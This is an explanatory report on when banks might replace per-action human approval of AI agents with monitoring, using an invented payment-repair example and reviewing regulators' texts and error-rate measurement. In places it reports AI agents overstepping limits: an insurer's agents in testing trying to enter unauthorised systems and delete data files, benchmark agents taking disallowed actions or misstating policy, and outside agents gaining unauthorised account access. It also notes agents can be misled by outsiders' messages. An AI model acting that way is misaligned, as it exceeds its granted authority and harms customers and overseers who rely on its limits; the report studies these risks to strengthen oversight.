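# Earned autonomy for bank AI agents: when a track record justifies removing human approval

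## What changes when a bank stops approving each action

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses steps and uses tools to carry out actions as well as give answers. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), describes systems that interpret an objective, plan several steps towards it and use digital services with little human intervention. In a bank, such an agent might collect the missing documents for a loan file or assemble account histories for a fraud analyst, two examples from PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks*. It might also repair payments.

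When a payment's details are missing or ambiguous, it can stop until someone corrects them. At BNY, a large American custody bank, an AI agent now does part of this work. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* describes how the agent works out whether "York" means a place in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code and passes the corrected payment to a person for review. Validations that used to take five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. These are a vendor's figures, since Microsoft sells AI to companies, but the design is still instructive because BNY deliberately kept the task narrow and kept a person to review the result.

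That person's role comes from a much older practice, which banks call maker-checker. One employee, the maker, creates a request, and another, the checker, approves it before it takes effect. Citi tells its business customers that the practice is useful because everyone makes a mistake sooner or later, however clever or well trained. *Operational risk* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, adds that someone who holds conflicting duties can conceal losses and errors if no second party is involved. When an agent proposes the action, it takes the maker's role, and an employee is still the checker.

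In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a bank's agent repairs 2,000 stopped payments a day. Under per-action approval, the agent looks up the missing details for each payment and proposes a correction, which an employee accepts, changes or rejects before the payment goes out. At one minute a check, this takes more than 33 hours of work a day, or between four and five full-time employees. Under monitoring only, the agent would release the payments itself, while people watched the results and could intervene. The saving is obvious, but what the bank gives up is harder to see because the approval step serves several purposes.

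### From approver to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. The payment examples in the table are invented.

| Role of the user | What the user does | In payment repair |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | An employee makes the repair and asks the agent to look up a bank code |
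| Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any time | An employee handles the awkward payments and edits the agent's other repairs |
| Consultant | Gives direction and feedback while the agent plans and does the work | The agent asks which of two customer records is current, then finishes the repair |
| Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent submits a finished repair for a yes or no |
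| Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The agent releases payments and an employee watches |

Replacing approval with monitoring is roughly the step from approver to observer in Feng and colleagues' terms. Their approver signs off only on actions that matter and the agent settles the rest alone, so a bank that checks all 2,000 repairs is stricter. Their observer has only logs and an emergency switch, while people who monitor a bank's agent could normally also try to recall a payment, lower a limit or put one type of action back under approval.

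Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A bank can require approval for every action a very capable agent takes, or let a less capable one run unattended on a simple task. So a better model does not by itself move a bank from one row of the table to the next. They think the risks of a fully autonomous agent, the last row, may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors can compound when nobody steps in. They allow exceptions for closed environments, which a payment system is not, and for work in which human intervention makes the result worse. The second exception could apply to payment repair if tired reviewers change repairs that were right, but a bank would have to show that from its own records.

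### What the approval step does

The most visible purpose of human approval is to stop an error before it takes effect, but it does not always succeed. Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, relays a Financial Times account of an internal transfer in April 2024 in which Citi credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and the official who checked the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry posted, and Citi reversed the entry some hours later. Citi did not confirm the amount but said that its detective controls had found the mistake and that its preventive controls would have kept any money from leaving the bank.

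Here approval failed and monitoring worked, but the 90-minute delay did no harm because the entry was between two of Citi's own ledger accounts. A repaired payment, by contrast, may go to a stranger's account at another bank, and 90 minutes is long enough for a thief to move the money on. With monitoring alone, a bank can still detect errors and respond to them, but it can prevent only those its software stops, for example by blocking payments above a set amount. How much that matters depends on whether the bank can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly reserves default standing permissions for routine tasks with low stakes and high reversibility. A correction that is still in an internal queue meets that test far better than a payment that another bank has already credited.

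Approval also produces evidence. Each time a reviewer accepts, changes or rejects a proposal, the bank gains one judged case, and the invented bank gains 2,000 a day. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system that runs scientific workflows, keeps every workflow submission behind human approval and collects failures and feedback as evidence that might later let a class of actions run unattended. Once approval ends, most of this evidence stops arriving. Complaints and returned payments continue, but they reveal only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. To go on measuring the error rate, a bank has to keep reviewing a randomly chosen share of actions, the retained sample. If the invented bank kept one in twenty, it would gain 100 judged cases a day and would need 20 days to collect what it used to collect in one. Judged cases are weak evidence if reviewers approve proposals without examining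 them, and Feng and colleagues list such "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver role.

Requiring a second person's approval also protects against misuse. As Citi tells its customers, a fraudster who deceives one person or steals their login still has to get past another. An agent needs this protection at least as much as an employee does, because it reads messages from outsiders, who can write them to mislead it. Monitoring preserves part of the deterrent, since a dishonest insider still has to fear discovery afterwards, but it does much less to deter a thief abroad who expects to be gone with the money by then.

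Finally, approval ties each decision to a named person. The Basel Committee's *General credit risk management* (2026), which deals with lending, calls for an audit trail that identifies who contributed to a credit decision and who made it. When a bank only monitors an agent, no employee decides where each payment should go. Responsibility passes to whoever granted the agent permission and whoever was supposed to monitor it. The bank can still hold named people accountable if it records who they are, but a manager now answers for thousands of decisions that no colleague saw in advance.

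### Earned autonomy and the comparison with employees

Under earned autonomy, people approve each of an agent's actions at first, then loosen control over one type of action at a time, when the record for that type justifies it. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes such autonomy as "earned, not assumed". In its scheme, the agent first drafts in isolation while a supervisor reviews everything. Next, a person must endorse its work. At the top tier, it acts alone and a person handles exceptions. To rise a tier, the agent needs a correction rate (the share of its outputs that reviewers had to correct) that is below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. If the organisation has a validated quality scorer, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then record an authorisation. The system demotes the agent without anyone's consent when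 the correction rate climbs too high.

The asymmetry is sensible, since a needless demotion takes up staff time, while a mistaken promotion can lose customers money. But taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent with no corrections, because it cannot have fewer than zero. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm and a language model as judge. It measured the quality of outputs but did not follow promoted agents to see whether they deserved promotion. The case for earned autonomy therefore rests more on argument than on trials. This is also true in payments, where PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Turn Proof Into Competitive Advantage* recommends it for repair work without reporting a test.

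People loosen their control over agents whether or not a rule allows it. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports figures from Anthropic's study of people using its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to the summary in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Out of habit, these users shift from approving actions to monitoring them. Programmers can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file, but a bank may not be able to reverse a payment. If the bank had also loosened its control out of habit, it would have no record of a decision to do so when a payment went wrong.

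Banks have a deliberate procedure of this kind for people. The Basel Committee's lending guidance describes how banks combine individual signing authority, joint authority and committees, depending on the size and nature of the loan, and says that authority should match the holder's expertise. A loan officer with a good record may get a higher limit. Some banks treat software in a similar way. BNY's agents have human managers, logins and performance reviews, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). By February 2026, BNY had 134 of them alongside about 48,100 human staff, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Delegation to software is not new. The FR's *AI's critical advantage is faster decisions, not fewer humans* cites trading algorithms that execute transactions within set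 limits and fraud systems that decline payments on their own. Much of the procedure for employees carries over to agents: a stated limit, a named person who grants it, regular review and the power to revoke it.

The comparison with an employee who has earned a higher limit fails because an agent can keep its name and login while a new model, prompt or tool changes its behaviour overnight. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) argues that an agent should not keep its authority after such a change just because its identity is the same. The bank may not even know about the change, since Deloitte warns that outside suppliers often share little about their model updates.

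An agent's errors also spread differently from an employee's, because one fault can affect every similar case. Suppose that 3% of the invented bank's stopped payments depend on an ambiguous place name, and that a fault makes the agent misread all of them. The result would be 60 wrong payments a day, or 300 in a five-day week. An employee who made the same mistake would affect only their own cases, and the discrepancy with colleagues' work would be visible. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) makes the related point that staff may struggle to spot unexpected actions in real time, and that these can compound while the agent keeps working. However, one fix to the agent can correct every later case at once, which a training course can't do for a department.

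People also bring safeguards that nobody had to program. Shajari notes that an employee with the technical power and formal right to do something may still hold back, out of professional duty or fear for their career. Agents do not respond to such pressures in the way people do, and a bank cannot assume that an agent will recognise an exceptional case and stop. The Basel Committee also lists an absence of at least two consecutive weeks among the traditional controls on staff, because a stand-in may find what the absent colleague had hidden, but an agent that works around the clock has no stand-in. Some of these safeguards have substitutes, such as independent approval in place of separated duties, but Shajari doubts that all of them do. Shajari therefore treats an agent's authority as reversible, so that it shrinks when the evidence for it weakens, such as when market conditions change, although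 a bank would seldom cut an experienced lender's limit for that reason.

### The decisions, in order

Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, names the limits of delegation, the consequence of errors and the power to intervene as matters for a bank to settle beforehand. The order counts as well. A bank that starts counting clean actions before it has defined a severe error, such as paying the wrong person, does not know what it is counting. For the invented bank the decisions run as follows:

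1. Which type of repair would the permission cover, within what limits, and what rate of severe errors could the bank accept?
2. Would the reviewers have caught the agent's errors, so that a clean record means clean work?
3. How many clean actions are enough to show that the error rate is acceptable?
4. Does the record include the difficult payments, or mostly easy ones?
5. In what steps will the bank remove approval, who signs each promotion, and how large a sample will people go on reviewing?
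6. Which errors or incidents bring approval back, and who can order it?
7. How much of the record still counts after a change to the model, the prompt or the tools?

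## How far banks have gone and what supervisors expect

Most financial firms are not yet deciding whether to remove human approval from AI agents. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that retail firms mostly keep people in the loop while piloting and starting to roll out more autonomous uses. The review drew on 140 written submissions and on meetings with firms, academics and consumer groups. It adopts the five user roles of Feng and colleagues, and finds that most people who work with AI in these firms are still operators or collaborators. Programming has gone further, with some coding agents leaving the developer only to guide or approve the work. A bank that let an agent release payments without human approval would be well ahead of most of the sector.

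### What the surveys count

Many of the review's figures come from a global survey of retail and wholesale financial firms, including banks, that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published in 2026. Of these firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached the more advanced stages, scaling or transformation. More than half of the industry respondents were piloting or had deployed agents, which were almost absent from related surveys two years earlier. Mills adds that most of these deployments are limited in scope and under human oversight.

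The share of firms with agents is a poor measure of how many have given up per-action approval, because it includes pilots as well as live systems and counts an agent that drafts a reply for an employee the same as one that sends it. The Bank of England and the FCA measured autonomy more directly in an earlier survey of about 120 UK financial firms. They reported in November 2024 that only 2% of the firms' AI uses made fully autonomous decisions. But most firms did not yet have agents, and the figure counts each use equally, however many decisions it makes. One fraud system that blocks payments on its own may make more decisions in a day than dozens of drafting tools.

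Mills also separates autonomy from automation. If a lender puts a new model into a loan assessment that software already decided, no employee loses an approval role. The lender could truthfully announce that its AI assesses loans without human approval and still have no experience of removing an approver. People also increasingly apply the word "agentic" to older rule-based workflows that have little autonomy, which adds to the confusion. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, are similarly sceptical of banks' claims about AI adoption, because there is no clear definition or way to gauge the return on the investment.

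Mills expects that by 2030 firms will be more likely to automate low-risk, routine and reversible work from end to end, and more likely to keep human approval or review for complex complaints, disputed transactions and possible fraud. Payment repair fits neither group neatly, because the work is routine but money credited to the wrong person can be hard to recover. The review's hypothetical examples of the observer role are agents that choose how to settle customer service requests and agents that manage a customer's balances and bills across several providers. Mills doubts that full autonomy would suit either current UK rules or public attitudes.

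### Named banks and their agents

A person still reviews the corrections BNY's repair agent makes, so the agent is not an example of AI acting without human approval. The bank counts 134 agents as digital employees, but that total doesn't show what each may do alone.

Customer service has clearer examples of AI acting without an employee's approval. It was also the most common customer-facing use in the Cambridge survey, at 74%. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish bank and payments company, said its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month. The assistant dealt directly with customers on matters including refunds and returns. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna then began recruiting people for customer service again.

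Even this case is weaker evidence about payments than it seems. A chatbot may explain, request or pay a refund, and each of these needs a different permission. The share of chats it handles counts all three together.

Before treating such a deployment as a precedent, another bank would need to know which action took effect without approval, how often, and how many severe errors followed. Klarna reported volume, speed and customer satisfaction, and Microsoft reported faster validations and fewer open investigations at BNY. These figures include neither a severe-error rate nor a threshold for promotion (the recorded decision to loosen control), so a bank could not derive a promotion rule from them.

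### Where banks have held agents back

In October 2026, American banks made news for restricting or blocking third-party AI agents, which customers use to manage their accounts, not the banks' own agents. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, names JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley among them. There had been reports of rogue agents gaining unauthorised access to accounts, and the banks said they had trouble telling which activity a customer had authorised.

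Banks differ in how they restrict outside AI agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let them log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can still give some data-sharing services read-only access. JPMorgan said it would block agents from client accounts. Bank of America is limiting their access to deposits while it works out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorised, and it believes a person should approve money leaving an account. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes the common position as letting agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

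These policies are weak evidence of what the same banks would let their own agents do. Lenders have a commercial motive for the policies, since they have told regulators that customers' agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. The two kinds of agent also raise different questions of authority. A bank may not know whether the customer wants a payment that an outside agent requests. But the customer has already ordered any stopped payment that the invented bank's agent repairs, so the bank only needs to know whether the corrected details still carry out that order.

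A bank that applied Bank of America's principle internally could not rely on monitoring alone for any repair that sends a customer's money to another bank, though it could for corrections that stay in an internal queue.

Two cases from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, concern institutions' own systems. The FSB's June 2026 consultation report describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the existing non-AI model. The new model did not do so consistently in tests, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. The second case appears in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). A large life insurer found in testing that its agents could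 be manipulated and could try to enter systems they were not authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

Both cases show institutions finding faults through deliberate tests, though neither involves a bank that withdrew a payment agent's permission. Such tests matter to any bank that plans to rely on a record of everyday work, because an agent could repair thousands of ordinary payments without encountering anyone trying to manipulate it.

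### Binding duties in the UK and the European Union

The UK's Senior Managers Regime is an important binding rule that applies to people. Under it, a bank assigns its main areas of responsibility to named executives. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can act against the executive in charge of the relevant area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Mills concludes that the regime still applies as AI becomes more autonomous. No firm argued for a different model of accountability, but many were considering how they would comply as they automated more. Mills expects that firms and regulators will have to work out the details.

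If an executive at the invented bank lets the agent release repairs without human approval and the agent later pays the wrong person, that single error, even if severe, would not prove the executive had failed in this duty, because reasonable steps do not guarantee perfect results. The bank's evidence for removing approval would matter more. A low correction rate would be a poor defence if reviewers had approved every proposal within seconds.

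Mills says firms need to do more than keep a person in the loop. They need to be clear about what that person does, what information they receive, when they can intervene, and how they record a challenge and escalate a problem. This applies whether the person approves the agent's actions or only observes them. Firms also remain responsible for the services they provide with third-party models, including agents bought from a supplier. The review's recommendations, which include monitoring the move to autonomous models and adapting the rules, are not binding, and the FCA's board and executive will decide on them.

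The European Union's AI Act directly requires human oversight, but only for certain uses. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, which the Act classes as high-risk unless the system is used to detect financial fraud. An agent that scored loan applicants would therefore need human oversight, but this provision would not require it for an agent that only repaired payments.

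Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. A lender that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

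Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each credit score. It does generally require two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, which suggests that legislators chose not to require prior confirmation for credit. A lender could therefore argue that monitoring satisfies the article, provided that its staff can in practice overturn a wrong score before it harms the applicant. Even then, EU data protection law separately restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone.

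The Act originally set these duties to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so lenders need to check which date is now in force.

### Guidance in the United States and Singapore

American banks have long followed supervisory guidance on testing and controlling statistical models. The latest version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, issued on 17 April jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance sets no standard of evidence for agents. Under the guidance, a bank's own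 risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for these systems.

The exclusion gives banks discretion, but they must still obey the law. Where the guidance does apply, it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An agent that repeatedly paid the wrong people could therefore cause legal trouble for its bank whether or not the guidance covered it.

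SR 26-2 can also cover one part of a system but not another. If the invented bank's agent consults a conventional fraud score before it releases a payment, the guidance covers the score but not the agent. The bank could have a carefully validated score and an agent that ignores or misreads it. The guidance does warn, more generally, that even a sound model can carry high risk when someone misapplies it.

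A bank is free to apply the Federal Reserve's principles to its agents. One is to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, using performance thresholds the bank has set. Another is "effective challenge", which is critical review by experts with enough independence and standing to get the model changed. The guidance also recommends that a bank consider further analysis before using a model beyond its original purpose. By the same reasoning, a clean record of correcting country codes would not justify letting an agent change account numbers.

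The three regulators also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, which would gather evidence and opinions but not set a standard. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports on a July speech by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who favours lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI. Payment repair might not count as low-risk, even for small payments, because one fault can recur in every similar case.

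The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, consulted on AI guidelines in November 2025 and had issued them by 7 October 2026, when Central Banking published *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026). Institutions can adopt different approaches in proportion to their risk profiles. MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, so a breach is not an offence, but MAS can consider how well an institution observes them when it assesses that institution's risk.

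Another Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026 for organisations in any sector. It recommends introducing agents gradually, for instance by limiting at first who can use them or which systems they can reach. This limits the damage from early mistakes, but it is not the same as earned autonomy, because a bank could widen an agent's access on a fixed timetable without ever looking at its errors.

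### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The FSB's practices cover the choice between approval and monitoring in more detail. According to DIGIT, the FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. The report sets out 12 voluntary practices that institutions can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. Four concern the whole organisation, and eight concern managing AI systems from selection to use. After a consultation that began in June, the FSB added considerations on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The June version explains the reasoning behind the practices on performance and human oversight.

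In that version, the FSB treats an AI system's track record as one factor in deciding how closely to assess it. A bank can use past performance to identify where it needs to look harder and to help set its benchmarks. It should also consider how much is at stake, how complex the system is, how widely it can act, and any recent changes to the system, its data or outside conditions. Relaxing scrutiny of a system with a good record would be consistent with the text, but the FSB does not endorse earned autonomy, because it does not present a good record as sufficient reason to remove human approval.

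In its consultation report, the FSB also asks institutions to specify performance thresholds that separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that indicate a serious problem. Where possible, institutions should set these thresholds before they see the results. Otherwise, a bank keen to save staff time could choose thresholds its agent had already met. The FSB acknowledges that setting thresholds in advance may be harder for agents. Measuring an agent's performance means checking whether its steps were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal. A count of wrong payments would not show, for example, that a payment-repair agent had opened the files of several unrelated customers before sending the money to the right account.

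The FSB describes several arrangements for human oversight and leaves the choice to the institution. Human approval of every decision may suit work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving health insurance claims. In other work, people may step in only periodically or when necessary. For example, a chatbot may answer routine questions and alert an employee when a customer is frustrated. Institutions can define triggers for moving between arrangements, based on performance measures or users' requests. That would allow both promotion and reversion (a return to tighter control). The FSB also suggests limiting agents' contact with outside systems until the institution is confident that the agents can act safely, but it doesn't specify what evidence would justify that confidence.

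The suggested controls for agents that execute financial transactions are more specific, and include an audit trail and approval by one or two people above a certain value. Another option is to deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute what it proposes. If 300 of the invented bank's 2,000 daily repairs exceeded the value limit, reviewers would spend five hours a day on approvals instead of more than 33. If a person had to execute every payment, the bank would save much less time, and the agent would not have reached monitoring only.

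Even with a low value limit, the 1,700 smaller payments could share one fault. The FSB warns that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as their use grows, and that a bank may need another AI system to help detect errors. If a bank removes approval because its reviewers cannot check 2,000 proposals a day, those reviewers are unlikely to catch every bad payment by watching the same 2,000 live. Monitoring has to rely on samples and automatic alerts, and people need enough time to act on any problems found.

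The FSB would also separate the people who monitor a system after deployment from those who designed and developed it, to keep the monitoring objective. It allows for boards to prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. At a bank with such a prohibition, even a flawless record would not qualify an agent to work without human approval in that area.

In Daly's article, Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, recommends that auditors test more than individual controls such as transaction approval. Dimitriadis wants them to also test the agent's authority and the whole sequence of its actions, including unexpected paths. Such tests could reveal the unnecessary file searches in the example above, but the recommendation doesn't bind banks.

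### Who sets the error rate

The table compares the main texts as they would apply to the invented bank's payment-repair agent if the bank operated in each jurisdiction.

| Text | Legal force | Does it cover the payment agent? | Who decides how good the record must be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Binding | Yes, through the responsible executive | The bank, whose executive must take reasonable steps |
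| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding once it applies | No, unless the agent also performs a high-risk task such as credit scoring | For credit scoring, the developer and the lender, within the Act's requirements |
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Guidance without enforceable standards | No, it excludes agentic AI | The bank, under its own governance |
| MAS guidelines | Guidance that can affect the supervisor's risk assessment | Yes, as part of the bank's use of AI | The bank, in proportion to its risk profile |
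| FSB sound practices | Voluntary | Yes | The bank, preferably before it sees the results |

Neither SR 26-2 nor Article 14 sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of reviewed actions, and the FSB tells institutions in its consultation report to specify their own thresholds. Singapore's proportionate approach also suggests that banks should not all use a single figure. Separate thresholds make sense because an error rate that is tolerable for internal document labels could be disastrous for large payments, and a minimum that suits a bank with 2,000 repairs a day may be useless to one with 20.

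The drawback of this flexibility is that banks judge themselves. If two banks had agents with identical records, one could remove human approval and the other could keep it without either departing from the FSB's practices. The more cautious bank would have higher staff costs, which would put pressure on it to remove approval too. A supervisor who later questioned a decision to remove approval would have no official numerical threshold to compare it with, and would have to examine how the bank chose its own.

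## Defining the permission and the error rate it must meet

Before a bank can set its own maximum error rate, it has to decide which actions the rate applies to and what counts as an error.

### Why a record has a scope

An agent's track record on one kind of work can be a poor guide to how it will do on another. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three language models, since overtaken by newer ones, on simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline. GPT-5 completed 79% of the retail tasks but only 60% of the airline tasks. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the retail tasks but lost to it on the airline tasks, so a company that chose between those two on their retail records would have picked the worse airline agent.

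The same applies within payment repair, where the payment's size, the customer and the agent's tools matter as well as the field the agent corrects. Large payments may attract more determined fraud than small ones. A company that pays the same 50 suppliers every month has a history the agent can check a repair against, while a new customer has none. An agent that could only read the customer database could not have corrupted it, so its record is no evidence that it would be safe with write access.

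Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026. The framework separates an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and access rights let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself how to act. Moving an agent from per-action approval to monitoring should increase only its autonomy. If the bank adds a tool at the same time, the agent's track record no longer covers everything it can do.

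One agent can therefore be under several levels of control at once. IMDA describes how Dayos, an AI automation company, scored each type of internal IT request before its agent went live. It considered how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A bank could sort its repairs in the same way, although Dayos sells the underlying product and a payment is harder to recover than a password is to reset.

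### One permission, written out

For the invented bank, a permission to repair payments without per-action approval might read as follows.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Action | Correct the country, town or bank code of the receiving bank on a stopped outgoing payment, then release it |
| Exclusions | No change to the account number, payee's name, amount or currency |
| Limits | £10,000 a payment and £3 million a day in total |
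| Customers | Businesses that have paid the same payee in the past 12 months |
| Tools | Read access to payment histories and the directory of bank codes; write access to the permitted fields only |
| Escalation | Pass the payment to an employee if the sources disagree, the fraud system has flagged it or the customer has asked to cancel it |
| Duration | Six months, for one named version of the agent |
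| Owner | The head of payment operations, who can withdraw the permission at any time |

For simplicity, the calculations below assume that all 2,000 daily repairs fall within this permission. In practice many would not, and the bank should leave those out of the record.

IMDA advises organisations to build limits into their systems where they can, because an agent might not follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. If the payment system rejects any change to an account number that comes from the agent's login, the exclusion holds even when the agent misreads its prompt. IMDA also recommends that an agent's authority be narrow, limited in time and non-transferable, and that people not grant an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a manager who may release payments only up to £5,000 could not sign the permission above.

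The Monetary Authority of Singapore has published a proposal for enforcing such limits as the agent works. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes a checkpoint where the agent must declare each action, and the system must authorise and assess it, before the action goes ahead. The proposal is not regulatory guidance, but firms have already applied it to payments, where agents can execute routine transactions within predefined mandates, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*. A checkpoint that tested only the limits in the table would block a £12,000 repair but pass a £9,000 repair to the wrong bank, so the bank still needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes within its limits.

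### What counts as an error

The most obvious error is a wrong outcome, but wrong outcomes differ in severity. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper without test data, Lonkar (2026) proposes that organisations assign severity classes before they see any results. The class depends on how the organisation uses the information. A wrong date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it determines a filing deadline. For the invented bank, a severe error could be any payment that reaches the wrong account, goes out twice or goes out after the customer has cancelled it. A misspelt town that delays a payment by an hour would be minor.

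The bank should count severe errors separately, because an average can hide them. Lonkar proves this for any weighted average. Suppose agents are scored on ten equally weighted fields. An agent that always gets the bank code wrong and the other nine fields right would misdirect every payment but score 90%, higher than an agent that gets each field right 85% of the time.

An agent can repair a payment so that it reaches the right account and still break a rule, for example by skipping a fraud check or releasing a payment that it should have passed to an employee. IMDA lists such unauthorised actions separately from erroneous ones. In the simulations by Cao and colleagues, agents committed at least one violation, such as a disallowed action or a false statement of policy, in 27% to 78% of the tasks that the benchmark scored as successes, depending on the model and domain. GPT-5's success rate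 in retail fell from 79% to 58% once violations counted as failures. A language model judged the violations, and the researchers checked all 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them.

Cao and colleagues disqualified a task for any violation, however slight. A bank would do better to grade violations by severity, since skipping a fraud check is serious even when the payment turns out to be genuine, while a redundant lookup is not. It should also list the forbidden routes in advance, because its reviewers could otherwise penalise legitimate routes they had not seen before, as the benchmark sometimes did when agents used alternatives its designers had not thought of.

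An agent can also achieve a low error rate by escalating too many cases. If the invented agent passed its 1,000 hardest repairs to employees each day, its error rate on the rest might be very low, but employees would still spend more than 16 hours a day in total on the repairs it escalated. Lonkar similarly argues that a document system's accuracy on the cases it keeps is not meaningful without the share of cases it keeps. A bank can set a maximum escalation rate and have someone judge whether each escalation in a sample was necessary.

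The correction rate counts both the errors reviewers caught and the correct repairs they changed unnecessarily, but leaves out the errors they accepted. Lonkar recommends recording these outcomes separately, along with cases that remain ambiguous.

### Errors that surface weeks later

The bank discovers some wrong payments only when a supplier complains that its money is missing, or when staff reconcile the bank's records with another bank's. Until then, the log shows these payments as successfully repaired. The most recent part of a track record therefore tends to understate the error rate.

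Suppose the invented agent makes one severe error a day that reviewers miss, and each error takes exactly 20 working days to surface. After 30 working days, the agent has made 30 of these errors, but the bank knows about only ten. If the bank divides those ten by all 60,000 repairs, it gets a rate of one in 6,000. It would get the true rate, one in 2,000, if it divided them by only the 20,000 repairs that were at least 20 working days old.

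The bank should therefore wait before counting a repair as clean. It can base the waiting period on past complaints and reconciliations, for instance by choosing the time within which 95% of known errors surfaced. The wait delays promotion by about a month in this example but needs little extra work. The bank should still record errors that surface later, so it has to be able to reopen old results.

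Waiting won't uncover errors that nobody reports, nor will a better review of the same file if it contains no sign of the mistake. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments under SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged all detectable errors instead of 60% of them, the number of jurisdictions that met their target through AI-only review rose only from 17 to 21. Some types of error remained undetectable however well the AI performed. Similarly, if a customer's records are out of date, a payment agent's repair may match every document in the file and still send the money to an account that the supplier no longer uses.

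### IDC's six conditions

The industry analyst IDC proposes a general test for when an AI system may act without human approval. *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026) requires a system to meet all six conditions at once for each activity. IDC drew the conditions from its research on AI in risk and compliance work. It does not report testing whether systems that met them went on to perform well.

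| IDC's condition | Can a bank measure it as written? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above the threshold on every relevant measure | Only after the bank chooses the measures, the thresholds and the period |
| The volume of real transactions is statistically significant, enough to rule out chance variation | No. Significance is not a property of a volume, and no volume removes chance entirely |
| People make no corrections of high or critical severity during the measurement window | Yes, once the bank defines severity and fixes the window, but it counts only the errors that reviewers catch |
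| The audit trail is complete for every measured activity | Yes. The bank can match each released payment to a log entry |
| Every output includes a rationale and a confidence indicator that reviewers can evaluate | In part. The bank can check that they are present, but a rationale can be clear and wrong |
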